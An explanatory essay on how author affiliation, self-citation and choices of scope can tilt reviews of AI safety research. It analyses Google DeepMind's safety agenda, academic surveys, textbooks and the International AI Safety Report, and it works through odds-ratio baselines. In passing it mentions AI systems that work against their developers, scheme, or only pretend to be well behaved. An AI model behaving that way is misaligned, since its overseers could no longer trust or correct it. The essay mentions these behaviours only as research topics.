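# Author affiliation, self-citation and agenda promotion in reviews of AI safety research

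## Reviews of AI safety research and who writes them

Technical AI safety research is the part of computer science that tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious unintended harm. Researchers train models to follow instructions, test them for dangerous abilities and look for ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily check. They divide their work into research programs, also called agendas, each with shared aims and methods. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. Debate researchers have two AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. Control researchers assume that a model may be working against its developers, and design procedures for getting useful work out of it anyway. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) describe the field in their survey *AI Alignment* as "tied together by a shared goal, as opposed to a shared methodology".

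Being skilled in one AI safety research program doesn't make a researcher particularly skilled at judging another, and there is no agreed test for ranking the programs, so whoever summarizes the field has to decide how much space to give each one. A field review is any document that surveys AI safety research, whether a survey paper, a research agenda, an annual list, a textbook or an intergovernmental report.

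Newcomers have the most obvious need for a review of the field. The *AI Safety Atlas* page on Manifund, which sought public funding for a textbook, argues that without a good summary, each newcomer spends hours piecing together the same concepts. An earlier Manifund appeal from the same project complained that courses rely on scattered links to blog posts and papers of uneven depth.

A foundation that wants to fund AI safety research needs to know who works on what and who already funds them. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* has this information for many programs. For unlearning, the attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, it lists an estimated 10 to 50 full-time researchers and names the funders.

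The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for officials. They may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Governments pass the report on to their own policymakers. The Australian government's web page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025, updated 2026), for example, presents it as scientific information for policy and names the country's representative on the advisory panel.

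All these readers turn to a review because they have not read the literature, so they will struggle to notice what the review leaves out.

### Five kinds of field review

The company research agenda is the easiest to classify. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), sets out how Google DeepMind, one of the frontier labs (the companies that build the most capable models), intends to prevent severe harm from very capable AI. All thirty authors did the work as company staff, so the company paid for it, and they present the result as "our approach". Not every frontier lab publishes such a plan. Arb Research lists OpenAI's public alignment agenda as "None" but points to several documents for Anthropic.

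Academics claim broader coverage in their surveys. Ji and colleagues first posted theirs in October 2023, and the journal *ACM Computing Surveys* published a version in 2025 as *AI Alignment: A Contemporary Survey*. Most of the two dozen authors work at Peking University, with others at Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the University of Southern California. In the acknowledgments of the February 2024 preprint, they thank eight readers and a designer and name no funder. Ji and colleagues write that they spotlight "almost all major research agendas in this field", but they concede that the field's boundaries are vague and call their own broad definition of alignment an explicit choice. They announced the survey in a forum post, also titled *AI Alignment*, where they said that they had relied mainly on academic references and asked readers to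 point out any they had missed.

Arb Research, a small research consultancy, publishes a list of AI safety research, now in its third year, with funding from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The list groups about 800 links by lab and by program, often with existing critiques alongside. Its compilers say that they are "not specialists in almost any of it". They define the field they survey narrowly, as technical work to stop future AI systems from having large unintended effects on the world. They also state more plainly than most reviewers what they leave out, including misuse, policy, AI rights and general tests of capability.

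Grey, Segerie and colleagues wrote the textbook *AI Safety Atlas* (2024) at the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), with funding from Open Philanthropy. They offer "a comprehensive framework" to policymakers, researchers, engineers and concerned citizens, and they end their introductory overview with the hope that the book will help readers join the community working on these problems. On its *Impact* page, CeSIA reports more than 1,000 students reached and more than 650 academic sources. The book is both a survey and a recruiting tool, which is normal for textbooks in a young field.

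*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2025) also offers a comprehensive guide, but it has no chapter named for interpretability or scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more able than their supervisors. Grey and colleagues devote a chapter to each. Hendrycks instead has chapters on safety engineering, complex systems and collective action problems, and the Center for AI Safety's announcement of the book, *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), describes it as the first text to combine this mix of disciplines. Neither selection is wrong, but students who read only one of the two will get different ideas of what the field mostly consists of, depending on which they choose.

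The intergovernmental report has the most complex authorship. At the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, 30 nations agreed to build a shared evidence base on the risks of advanced AI. The UK government, as host, commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to deliver it. Secretariat staff work at the UK's AI Security Institute and at Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The UK government has said it will keep providing the secretariat until the parties agree on a long-term international home.

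Bengio and colleagues describe a writing team of over 30 for the 2026 International AI Safety Report. They use the figure of 100 for everyone who guided the work, including panel members nominated by governments and international bodies. The Office of the Chair, however, credits over 100 independent experts as authors in its press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The smaller figure is the relevant one for authorship, since the writers had full discretion over the content and the panel gave only technical feedback. None of the writers lists a frontier lab as an employer, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the industry reviewers who commented on a draft.

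Bengio and colleagues claim to synthesize the evidence within a stated scope, and they make no policy recommendations. For the 2026 edition, they narrowed that scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They therefore dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had addressed. They acknowledge the change and refer readers to other assessments for the broader concerns.

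What readers can fairly criticize depends on what authors claim to offer. If half the references in a company's research agenda were to its own papers, that would be no fault, because people who plan to build on their own methods should cite them. The same proportion would need explaining in a survey whose authors promise to cover nearly every program. Arb Research says at the outset that its list excludes AI policy, so readers cannot fairly criticize that omission, but they could fairly criticize a thin entry on interpretability.

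In practice, claims about one firm's plan and claims about the whole field overlap. Shah and colleagues hope that their paper will help build consensus on standards and best practices, a broader aim than one firm's plan requires. A newcomer who finds a company agenda on a course reading list may mistake it for a survey of the field. Stating a paper's scope is also only a partial defense of what it omits. A minister who reads only the 2026 edition of the international report will see a clear statement that it excludes privacy, but will still learn nothing about privacy from it.

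### Affiliation, self-citation, promotion and interest

An author's affiliation is the institution that employs the author or that the author names on the document. An author may have several affiliations, and a title page may list only some of them. Bengio lists a university, Mila, and LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop safer AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Arb Research also lists Hendrycks as an adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

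An author self-citation is a reference that shares at least one author with the document citing it. An institutional self-citation is a reference with at least one author from an institution that also employs one of the citing document's authors. The number of authors affects how much each measure captures. When thirty people from one company sign an agenda, almost anything their teams have published will share an author with it, so most citations to the teams' work count as author self-citations. With a single author such as Hendrycks, the author measure includes only Hendrycks's own papers and excludes those that colleagues at the center wrote without the director.

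Neither count measures favoritism. Agenda promotion means giving a research program more space, citations or favorable wording than a disinterested reviewer would, whether or not the author intends it. Such a reviewer may not exist, so to say that a program got too many references, one has to estimate its baseline share, the share a disinterested reviewer would have given it. A program that produced a third of the good work in the field deserves about a third of the attention, even from its own members.

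A competing interest is a financial, professional or personal tie that could sway an author's judgment. Shares in an AI company are the standard example, but a grant due for renewal or a career spent on one method also counts. An author with a serious competing interest can still write a scrupulous review.

Personal ties are hard to avoid in a field this small. Kwan Yee Ng co-wrote the Peking University survey and belongs to the international report's writing group. Anca Dragan commented on a draft of the survey and later signed Google DeepMind's agenda. Fabien Roger advised on the *AI Safety Atlas*, and Arb Research lists Roger among Anthropic's researchers. Hendrycks wrote one of the textbooks and informally reviewed the international report. A rule that excluded everyone with a stake would also exclude most of the people who know the subject.

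### Three reasons a review might favor its authors' work

An interpretability team might write a survey of the whole field of AI safety in which interpretability fills a third of the pages and most of the papers cited in that third are the team's own. This could have at least three explanations, which imply quite different things about the team.

The imbalance may arise because the reviewers find their own work easier to write about. They remember which of their results held up and which quietly failed to replicate. To write about debate with the same confidence, they would have to spend weeks on an unfamiliar literature before their deadline.

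Reviewers may also give their own research program extra space because they believe in it. Many interpretability researchers chose the field because they already thought it was the best hope, and would have written the same survey from a university post with no funding at stake. If they are right about its promise, the extra space is not a distortion, because a disinterested reviewer with perfect judgment would have given it the same amount. Nobody can currently settle whether they are right, because the programs aim at dangers that mostly lie in the future.

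The remaining possibility is that authors stand to gain. Attention brings a research program citations, job applicants and grants. It also brings a company the good opinion of regulators, who may come to treat the methods in its agenda as the industry's standard. Authors can be influenced by these benefits without being cynical, since people easily find their own field important when their salary comes from it.

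A reviewer's conviction, familiarity with a team's methods, and concern for reputation could all produce the same reference list. They are even harder to tell apart because they reinforce one another. For example, a researcher may join a team out of conviction, learn its methods better than any others, and after five years have a reputation that would suffer if the methods turned out not to work.

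Authors' conduct over time is a little more informative than the list. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a network's activity into parts that a person can recognize, and announced that it would give the tool lower priority. A team interested only in promotion would have had reason to do neither. This is decent evidence against the crudest version of the claim that authors write for their own gain, though only for that team and that tool. It does not rule out promotion of the wider research program, which a group can continue after dropping one method. Neel Nanda, a leader of the same team, published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in the same year.

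Each cause calls for a different remedy. If a review omits papers because its authors don't know them, outside readers can supply them. Outside readers are less effective against conviction, where it helps more to have a co-author who disagrees and has the power to change the text. Disclosing grants and shareholdings addresses financial gain, but it does not help readers identify papers the authors never read.

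Reviews by people with no stake in any research program have drawbacks too. Arb Research's compilers come close to having no stake, but they spent only about two hours on each entry. They also acknowledge a bias unrelated to their employer. They try to include early and hard-to-describe work but generally fail, so their list mostly covers problems on which someone can already write a paper. This favors programs that have large teams and publish regularly, including the frontier labs' own.

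## Measuring self-citation

Nobody can read reviewers' motives off a reference list, but anyone with some patience can count how often reviewers cite themselves. For the author version, the counter needs only names:

*Author self-citation rate = references that share at least one author with the review ÷ all references in the review*

For the institutional version, the counter also has to know where everyone works:

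*Institutional self-citation rate = references with at least one author from an institution that employs an author of the review ÷ all references in the review*

The author and institutional self-citation rates can differ a great deal. Suppose a review has 100 references and three authors, two from a small company lab and one from a large university. Twelve of the references have at least one of the three as an author, so the author rate is 12%. Colleagues at the lab wrote another 9 and other people at the university wrote 14 more, which makes the institutional rate 35%. Much of that comes from university staff whom the co-author may never have met, so someone worried about the company's influence would do better to count only the lab's papers.

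Job changes complicate the institutional count. For example, a researcher might write a paper at Anthropic, move to Google DeepMind, and cite that paper in a review there. This is an author self-citation, but it is not an institutional one if papers are classified by the employer printed on them. The institutional rate can therefore leave out papers that the author rate includes.

People who study citations sometimes instead measure what share of the citations a researcher *receives* come from the researcher's own papers. This helps to tell whether a reputation rests on self-citation. It is no use for judging a review, because reviewers choose what to cite but don't control who cites them.

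Neither rate measures how much emphasis a review gives each paper. A paper that a review discusses for two pages counts as one reference, and so does a paper cited in a string of six.

### Why a raw rate shows no favoritism

If a review of AI safety research has 300 references and 45 are to papers from the authors' own lab, the lab's share is 15%. Whether that is high depends on the baseline, which is the share a reviewer who did not favor the lab would have given it. The baseline can be estimated in more than one way.

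Suppose the lab wrote 5% of the papers eligible for the review. A reviewer who drew evenly from those papers would have cited the lab about 15 times. The review's odds of citing the lab are 45 to 255, or 0.176, and the baseline odds are 5 to 95, or 0.053. The odds ratio is therefore about 3.4, which looks like strong favoritism.

If the same lab's papers instead held 20% of all citations in the field, the baseline odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25, and the ratio for the same review would fall to about 0.7. A reviewer who followed the field's citing habits would have cited the lab 60 times, so the authors would now appear to cite their own lab less than expected.

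If *s* is the lab's share of the references and *b* is its baseline share, the general formula is:

*Odds ratio = [s ÷ (1 − s)] ÷ [b ÷ (1 − b)]*

The odds ratio can be read as the relative weight reviewers give their own lab's papers. If reviewers fill their list from a pool of papers and give each paper from their own lab *w* times the weight of any other, the lab's share of the list will be *wb* ÷ (*wb* + 1 − *b*). Setting this equal to *s* and solving for *w* gives the odds ratio. A ratio of 3.4 means that the reviewers behaved as if they gave each of their lab's papers 3.4 times the weight of any other.

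Plain division (15% over 5% is 3) is easier to follow and gives nearly the same result when the shares are small. It works poorly for dominant labs, because a lab with a baseline of 40% could never score above 2.5, even if its reviewers cited only the lab's own work.

The choice of baseline affects the result much more than chance does. If the 300 references were independent draws, which they are not quite, the margin of error on the 15% would be about plus or minus 4 percentage points. The odds ratio would then lie between about 2.3 and 4.5 against the 5% baseline, and between about 0.5 and 0.9 against the 20% baseline. Neither range includes 1, so the same list could support a claim of statistically significant favoritism or statistically significant modesty, depending on which baseline the analyst chooses.

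A baseline that counts papers is easy to check, but it gives a minor workshop paper the same weight as one that started a research program, which is unfair to a lab that publishes a few good papers. Citation counts are a better measure of importance, but they already reflect any existing favoritism, including the lab's habit of citing itself and the effect of earlier reviews by the same people.

Counting only outsiders' citations removes part of that problem. Suppose the field's papers contain 1,000 citations, 200 of them to the lab, and the lab's own papers account for 150 of the total, including 80 to the lab itself. Outsiders then made 850 citations, of which 120, or about 14%, were to the lab. Against that baseline, the odds ratio for the imaginary review is about 1.1, which is close to no preference. This is probably the most defensible of the three baselines, though outsiders may also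 cite a lab because it is famous.

A lab's share of the literature depends on which papers count as eligible. A lab that has grown quickly may have written 5% of all safety papers but 12% of those from the last two years, and a review of recent work should be compared with the larger figure. Similarly, a lab that specializes in interpretability will have a larger share of interpretability papers than of safety papers as a whole.

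A rough baseline does exist for research programs, as opposed to labs. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of how AI safety research deals with anti-Blackness, counts 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 by topic. Interpretability accounts for 761 of them (34.9%). Red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, accounts for 422 (19.3%), and alignment training for 398 (18.2%). Other programs make up the remaining 28% or so.

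By that count, an interpretability team that gave its own program a third of a survey would almost exactly match the program's share of papers. But 97.1% of the safety papers in the sample appeared at conferences and other venues for machine learning and language processing. The sample omits work published only on forums or company websites, so the baseline is probably too low for programs that rely on those outlets. The count also does not show how much of the interpretability third should go to the team's own papers.

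### Company-funded papers

At least two studies have corrected citation counts for a baseline, but both cover AI papers in general and compare broad groups of authors, not single labs. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022 and about 1.8 million citations in those papers. The full title also claims "Greater Insularity" for company-funded papers, meaning that they cite other company-funded papers more than the baseline predicts.

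They sorted the papers by the funders named in their acknowledgments. Companies had funded 4,801 papers, and public or nonprofit bodies had funded 25,190. The other 19,820 listed no funder. One person classified the more common funders by hand, and software then matched the rarer names against the resulting list of companies.

Their measure of attention, the Citation Preference Ratio, uses a baseline of paper counts:

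*Citation Preference Ratio = citations to a group ÷ (all citations × the group's share of papers)*

A ratio of 1 means that AI papers cite the group in proportion to its size. The ratio for company-funded papers had passed 1 by 2021. The group's advantage looks larger in their average citation counts, which were 304 for company-funded papers, 171 for papers with public or nonprofit money and 49 for papers with no named funder. Multiplying those averages by the group sizes gives company-funded papers about 22% of the citations, though they make up just under 10% of the papers.

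These real data show the same situation as the imaginary lab. If 15% of a review's references were to company-funded papers, the odds ratio would be about 1.7 measured against their share of papers and about 0.6 measured against their share of citations.

To measure insularity, Gnewuch and Ruas therefore needed a baseline that allows for popularity. They used Outgoing Relative Citational Prominence (ORCP), which earlier researchers had designed to compare academic fields:

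*ORCP = the share of company-funded papers' citations that go to a group − the average of that share over all three funding groups*

If everyone cites company-funded papers heavily, both terms rise and the difference does not change. Company-funded papers scored 2% toward other company-funded papers, or two percentage points above average. The average includes the company-funded papers themselves, which shrinks the difference. The gap is three points when they are compared only with the mean of the other two groups.

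Three points is not much, and the title's claim holds only if company-funded papers favor themselves more than other papers do. Gnewuch and Ruas report the opposite. By their measure, company-funded, publicly funded and unfunded papers all cite their own kind more than average, but company-funded papers do so the least. Their title and abstract therefore overstate what they found.

The title can be partly defended. ORCP is measured in percentage points, and the same number of points is a larger relative change for a small group than for one that already gets half of all citations. Going from 20% to 23% is an odds ratio of about 1.19, while going from 50% to 53% is about 1.13. A relative measure could conceivably reverse the ranking, but the paper does not use one to argue for insularity. Gnewuch and Ruas also found that company-funded papers direct 77% of their citations to ten fields, compared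 with 75% for publicly funded papers and 72% for unfunded ones. This is some evidence that company-funded papers cite a narrower range of subjects, but not that they favor other company-funded papers.

Even a positive score doesn't show whether a group overcites its own papers or the other groups undercite them. For any group of cited papers, the three ORCP scores must add up to zero, because each is a distance from the same average. If company-funded papers score plus two toward their own group, the other two groups' scores toward company-funded papers must add up to minus two.

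Subject matter could also produce the score without favoritism. Of the company-funded papers, 31% are in language processing and 27% in computer vision. Language papers mostly cite other language papers, and the ORCP formula does not adjust for field.

The title's remaining claim, a "Larger Recency Bias", is true, but the effect is small. The average reference in a company-funded paper was 4.79 years old, against 5.03 in an unfunded one, a difference of about three months. Citations in all groups peaked at papers two years old, so a lab's share of recent papers is a better baseline for its expected citations than its share of all papers.

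### Company teams

Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, used the authors' employers, and not funding, to classify papers as the work of academic, industry or mixed teams. Their sample was hundreds of thousands of conference papers from 1995 to 2020, taken from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of publications.

They define excess self-citation for industry teams as a difference between two differences. Stripped of its terms for publication dates, the formula is:

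*Excess = (industry teams' rate of citing industry − everyone's rate of citing industry) − (industry teams' rate of citing academia − everyone's rate of citing academia)*

Suppose that papers in general give 20% of their citations to industry teams and 60% to academic teams, with the rest going to mixed teams, while industry teams give 30% to industry and 50% to academia. The excess is then 10 − (−10), or 20 points. Only ten citations in every hundred have moved from academia to industry, but the formula counts each one twice, once as a gain and once as a loss. An excess of 20 points is therefore a smaller effect than it sounds, and it should not be compared with an ORCP score.

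Liang and colleagues found that industry teams favored citing industry papers more strongly than academic teams favored citing academic ones, and they call this an "industry bubble". They present the result in a graph over time and give no number in the text, so it shows the direction of the difference but not a usable estimate of its size.

The excess formula corrects for everyone's citation habits, which matters because industry papers are widely cited. Among papers from 2015, those by industry teams were about 74% more likely than those by academic teams to be in the most-cited tenth. However, the formula does not correct for differences in what the teams work on. In 2022 industry teams produced 25 state-of-the-art language and vision models and academic teams produced two, so an industry team that builds very large models has mostly other industry teams to cite. Liang and colleagues controlled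 for field, team size and seniority when they compared the teams' impact and novelty, but the excess formula has no such controls.

The two studies appear to disagree about whether companies are more insular, probably in part because of how papers were sorted. Staff researchers have little reason to thank their own employer for funding. Shah and colleagues, for instance, thank other people at Google DeepMind for comments and name no funder. Under the rule that Gnewuch and Ruas used, a conference paper with those acknowledgments would count as unfunded, even though a company paid all its authors' salaries. Their unfunded group must therefore include some company research, which blurs the comparison. They warn that acknowledgments understate industry's presence.

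Sorting by employer is closer to what matters for a field review, so the finding of Liang and colleagues deserves somewhat more weight, even without a number. But both studies count a Google paper that cites a Meta paper as inward-looking, although the companies are competitors and such a citation is not self-citation. Neither study gives the rate at which a company's authors cite their own company, and neither deals with reviews or safety.

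### Google DeepMind's reference list

The research agenda by Shah and colleagues lists 678 references. No published count of its self-citations has turned up, so the figures below come from a hand count of every reference whose printed names include at least one of the agenda's thirty authors.

The count is 65, which makes the author self-citation rate 9.6%.

The count excludes two papers on the list, one about tricking models with invented personas and one about scheming by AI systems, because the "R. Shah" credited on them is not the agenda's lead author. Including them would raise the count to 67, or 9.9%.

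A larger source of error instead lowers the measured rate. The reference list cuts off long author lists after about ten names, so the count misses any of the thirty who appear further down. Two reports on Google's Gemini models count as other people's work for this reason. The true author rate is at least 9.6% and may be much higher.

The self-citations are unevenly spread. Neel Nanda is on 20 of the 65, nearly all of them about interpretability. The lead author, Rohin Shah, is on 10 (1.5% of the whole reference list), and the last author, Anca Dragan, is on 8 (1.2%). Thirteen of Nanda's papers have none of the agenda's other 29 authors among their printed authors. If Nanda had not signed the agenda, the same reference list would contain 52 self-citations, a rate of 7.7%.

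Of the 65, 45 list only one of the thirty names, so most of these references are not joint work by the team that wrote the agenda. Several come from earlier jobs. Nanda co-wrote two of the papers while at Anthropic, and Dragan wrote most of the eight as a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. These papers raise the author rate but don't promote Google DeepMind.

The list also contains plenty of company work that the author count misses. The papers on AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and on the company's Go-playing systems are Google DeepMind research, but none of the thirty is among their printed authors. An institutional rate would include these papers and would almost certainly be higher than 9.6%, especially if Google's other research groups counted as the same institution. The reference list gives no affiliations, so calculating that rate would mean looking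 them up for several hundred documents.

The denominator is also debatable. The 678 references include works that no AI lab could have written, such as Hobbes's *Leviathan*, Vonnegut's *Cat's Cradle* and a book on airline deregulation, and these lower the rate. If only half of the references were about AI safety, and all 65 self-citations fell in that half, the rate would be about 19%. It would actually be lower, since one of the self-citations is a paper on image recognition that Samuel Albanie co-wrote.

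Again, whether 9.6% is high depends on the share of eligible work that the thirty authors produced, which nobody seems to have measured. The table gives the odds ratio for the 65 self-citations under four assumed baselines.

| Assumed baseline share | Self-citations expected among 678 references | Odds ratio for the actual 65 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 14 | 5.2 |
| 5% | 34 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 68 | 0.95 |
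| 20% | 136 | 0.42 |

The sample of 2,182 papers behind *Whose Safety?* allows a rough check on which rows are realistic. Five percent of the sample would be 109 papers, or between three and four for each of the thirty authors if they never wrote together. A group with several prolific members could have written that many, but not the 436 papers that 20% would require. Relative to their share of papers, the agenda's authors therefore probably do cite themselves more than they would if they drew citations evenly.

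A citation baseline could change that. The 65 include the 2017 paper by Paul Christiano, Shane Legg and others on training AI from human preferences. It underlies much of how companies now train chatbots, and any reviewer would cite it. The document is also a company's own plan, so a ratio of 2 or even 5 would not be evidence of anything improper.

A self-citation count would be more informative for the survey by Ji and colleagues, who call it comprehensive in the preprint's title, but no reliable count has turned up. Namesakes are a much worse problem here, because reference lists shorten first names to initials and Ji's co-authors include a "K. Wang" and a "B. Zhang". Google DeepMind's reference list, for example, includes the survey with both of those names, and also has a "K. Wang" and a "B. Zhang" on papers by other people.

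## How scope and wording favor the authors' program

Authors' choice of which problems to cover matters more than their choice of which papers to cite. If they define the problem so that only their own methods address it, they can cite every relevant paper fairly and still recommend their own work. Choices of scope are also hard to criticize, because every document needs limits and most limits have a sensible reason.

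### How Google DeepMind narrowed its agenda

Shah and colleagues explain nearly every limit they set, which makes their agenda a good one to examine. The agenda, published in April 2025, covers only severe harm, meaning incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". They leave the exact threshold to society, but they exclude any harm that happens regularly. A fatal crash by a self-driving car does not count, because people already die in ordinary car crashes. The same rule excludes much of the harm that AI systems do today, such as treating loan applicants unfairly, because it is common. The rule exists because a company can deal with ordinary harms by releasing a product in stages and fixing problems as they appear, but nobody can use trial and error on a catastrophe.

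The agenda distinguishes four risk areas. Misuse is when a person deliberately gets an AI system to do harm. Misalignment is when the system knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend. A mistake is harm that the system causes without knowing it. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organizations and AI systems, where correcting any one of them would not have prevented the harm. The rest of the agenda covers only misuse and misalignment.

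Shah and colleagues exclude mistakes from their scope because they expect ordinary safety engineering to handle them. Testing, gradual deployment and automatic checks already make catastrophic human error very rare, and Shah and colleagues expect the same precautions to work about as well for AI. They name two exceptions. An AI system doing original research might invent something dangerous without realizing it, and armed forces under competitive pressure might deploy a system despite the risks. The argument is convincing for a power grid, whose operators know what failure looks like, but less so for an invention that nobody has seen before.

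Shah and colleagues leave out structural risks because a developer can do little about them, and each tends to need its own solution, often a new norm or institution. Their examples include people gradually losing political and economic control to AI systems, and surveillance that makes dictatorships permanent. A permanent dictatorship would surely count as severe harm, so they must be leaving it out because a company's technical staff can't fix it. This is a fair division of labor, but it means that the adversary in the two remaining areas is either a user or the AI system. The agenda leaves commercial incentives and races between companies, including Google, to others. Shah and colleagues do warn that competition could cause a race to the bottom on safety, and they call governance "equally if not more important" than technical work. But a reader who skips their discussion of limitations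 may not realize how much they have set aside.

Shah and colleagues' definition of misalignment also affects the scope. Some researchers use "alignment" for the problem of getting many AI systems to serve many people with conflicting interests. Shah and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they would count most failures of this kind as structural, and therefore outside the agenda. But their definition is unusually broad in another respect, since a system can "knowingly" do harm through a learned bias that it could not put into words, so they did not simply choose the narrowest scope that fit their own work.

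Their assumptions about the future exclude still more. They are highly uncertain when powerful AI will arrive but find it plausible that it will be by 2030. They therefore want an "anytime" approach, which the company could put into practice quickly, and focus on methods that fit easily into current model training. They also assume approximate continuity, meaning that a modest increase in computing power or research effort will not suddenly make AI systems far more capable. If that is right, they can test their methods on today's models and leave defenses against much more powerful systems for later. These assumptions count against slower research, such as agent foundations (the mathematical theory of what it is to have goals and act on them) and formal methods (attempts to prove that a system will behave as intended).

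How strongly does a plausible arrival date of 2030 favor quick methods? Suppose that a quick method has a 10% chance of preventing a disaster, while a slower one has a 20% chance but is useless if powerful AI arrives before it is ready. If *p* is the probability that powerful AI arrives too soon, then:

*Value of the slower method = 20% × (1 − p)*

The slower method is better whenever *p* is below 50%. Someone who finds arrival by 2030 plausible might put *p* at 20% or 70%, so plausibility alone doesn't determine which method is better. Even at 70%, it would make sense for someone to work on the slower method, since a second team on the quick one would probably add less than the first did.

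Shah and colleagues accept much of this. They write that longer-term research bets, such as agent foundations, the science of deep learning and formal methods, are also worth investing in. They present the focus on quick methods as right for a frontier developer's main safety plan, without claiming that it is right for the whole field. They also say that they do not aim to be exhaustive and are giving their own judgment of what such a company should invest in. For broader coverage, they cite five earlier literature reviews, three of which have first authors who also signed the agenda (Tom Everitt, Zachary Kenton and Rohin Shah).

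This is a good defense against the charge of misrepresenting the field, but it does not explain why they chose these particular methods.

### Which methods stayed in

Shah and colleagues leave out agent foundations and the science of deep learning because, like most of the areas they omit, these are "not yet mature enough that we are confident they will add value". Several areas they include would also have trouble meeting that standard.

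The agenda's authors give interpretability a long section, although they describe it as "still quite nascent" and write that it has not yet made possible the applications they most want, such as detecting a model that only pretends to be well behaved. They rate how much confidence each of seven interpretability techniques can give, with five rated "low", two "medium" and none "high".

The evidence for debate is also mixed, as their own summary shows. Most experiments use a reading test in which the debaters can see the whole text but the judge can see only short quotations from it. In two early studies with human debaters, debate did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. A later study found that strong human debaters helped, but GPT-4 in their place did not. Kenton, who signed the agenda, led a 2024 study that used a wider range of tasks. When the judge, a weaker AI model, had the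 same information as the debaters, debate did not significantly beat asking the judge directly. Training the debaters has given somewhat better results, including a gain of about 4% in judges' accuracy in one study. An experiment with debates about code had mostly negative results.

None of this shows that debate or interpretability is a poor research direction. Researchers can run experiments on current models in both areas and find out when they are wrong, which is much harder in agent foundations. That is a sensible reason to prefer them, but it concerns testability, not maturity. Preferring testable work also suits an organization that has large models and staff who know how to experiment on them.

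The methods in the agenda closely match Google DeepMind's safety teams. The table shows the agenda beside the teams as Arb Research listed them later in 2025.

| Google DeepMind safety team | Corresponding part of the agenda |
| --- | --- |
| Amplified oversight | Amplified oversight, including debate |
| Interpretability | Interpretability |
| Loss of Control | Monitoring, control and stress tests |
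| Frontier Safety Risk Assessment | Threat modeling and tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Mitigations | Refusal training and resistance to jailbreaks |
| Automated alignment research | No section of its own |
| Causal Incentives Working Group | No section of its own |

Five of the seven teams have an obvious place in the agenda. But a company that thinks debate is important will hire people who agree, and it may have reorganized its teams to fit the agenda, since the list of teams came later. The match therefore can't show whether the authors chose the methods on their merits.

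Some passages are hard to explain as simple promotion. Shah and colleagues report the weak results on debate in detail, including their own. They also decline to pursue one kind of interpretability, reverse-engineering a model directly from its weights, which they consider "extremely ambitious and unlikely to scale". The examples they cite of this approach include a paper led by their co-author Neel Nanda. Shah wrote in an online comment that the team prefers producing knowledge to advocacy, though without ruling advocacy out. Shah's example was how much time to spend building influence inside the company to get safety measures into its products. All of this is evidence only against deliberate promotion.

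### The comparison with Anthropic and OpenAI

Shah and colleagues give three sentences of their 100-plus-page paper to the plans of their two main competitors. They describe their own approach as most similar to Anthropic's, but with "significantly more emphasis on robust training, monitoring and security". Robust training means seeking out the situations in which a model behaves badly and training it on them. They write that OpenAI "focuses on automating alignment research", whereas they see automation as a way to speed up the work, not its main aim.

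Shah and colleagues cite a 2022 document, with Jan Leike as lead author, for OpenAI's plan. OpenAI later set up a Superalignment team, co-led by Leike, to pursue the same idea. In May 2024 it disbanded the team, and Leike moved to Anthropic. Arb Research lists him as the head of Anthropic's work on scalable alignment and could not name a successor to the Superalignment team at OpenAI. When Shah and colleagues used the present tense "focuses" for OpenAI's plan in April 2025, its lead author had been at Anthropic for almost a year. OpenAI may still have wanted to automate alignment research by then, but a document from 2022 can't establish that.

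For Anthropic, Shah and colleagues cite a 2023 statement that considers possibilities ranging from alignment being fairly easy to its being impossible for very capable systems. This is probably the "old vague view" that Arb Research lists as one of four sources for Anthropic's agenda. Another of the four is Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, published in January 2025, three months before Google DeepMind's agenda. It recommends work on monitoring and on resistance to adversarial attacks, among other topics. That makes the difference between the companies look smaller than Shah and colleagues suggest, although a list of topics doesn't show which company puts more effort into them.

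Shah and colleagues had some reason to cite the older statement, because Anthropic's recommendations are a list of open problems for outside researchers rather than a company plan. The team says the list is incomplete and includes directions they lack the capacity to pursue. This makes the list less likely to favor Anthropic's existing projects, though it could still lead outsiders to do the research Anthropic finds most useful.

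The topics overlap heavily with Google DeepMind's. Both companies want better tests for dangerous capabilities and bad motives, a better understanding of what happens inside a model, and ways to oversee systems that people can't easily check. Their agreement is some evidence that the topics are good, since competitors gain nothing from flattering each other. The evidence would be stronger if their positions were independent, but both sell large language models and need methods that work on them, so they have the same reason to pass over agent foundations.

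### One method seen from inside and outside

Shah and colleagues write that, in training a model to have the right goals, they "follow the standard ML playbook". They want to give the model better feedback, use that feedback to improve it, and then work out where it needs more. The phrase makes the plan sound like normal engineering, and much of it is, since companies already train their models on feedback. But the first step is not standard, because people have to judge work beyond their own abilities, with AI systems helping them find flaws. Elsewhere in the agenda, Shah and colleagues describe misalignment as an open problem and admit that they don't know whether this kind of oversight will be effective.

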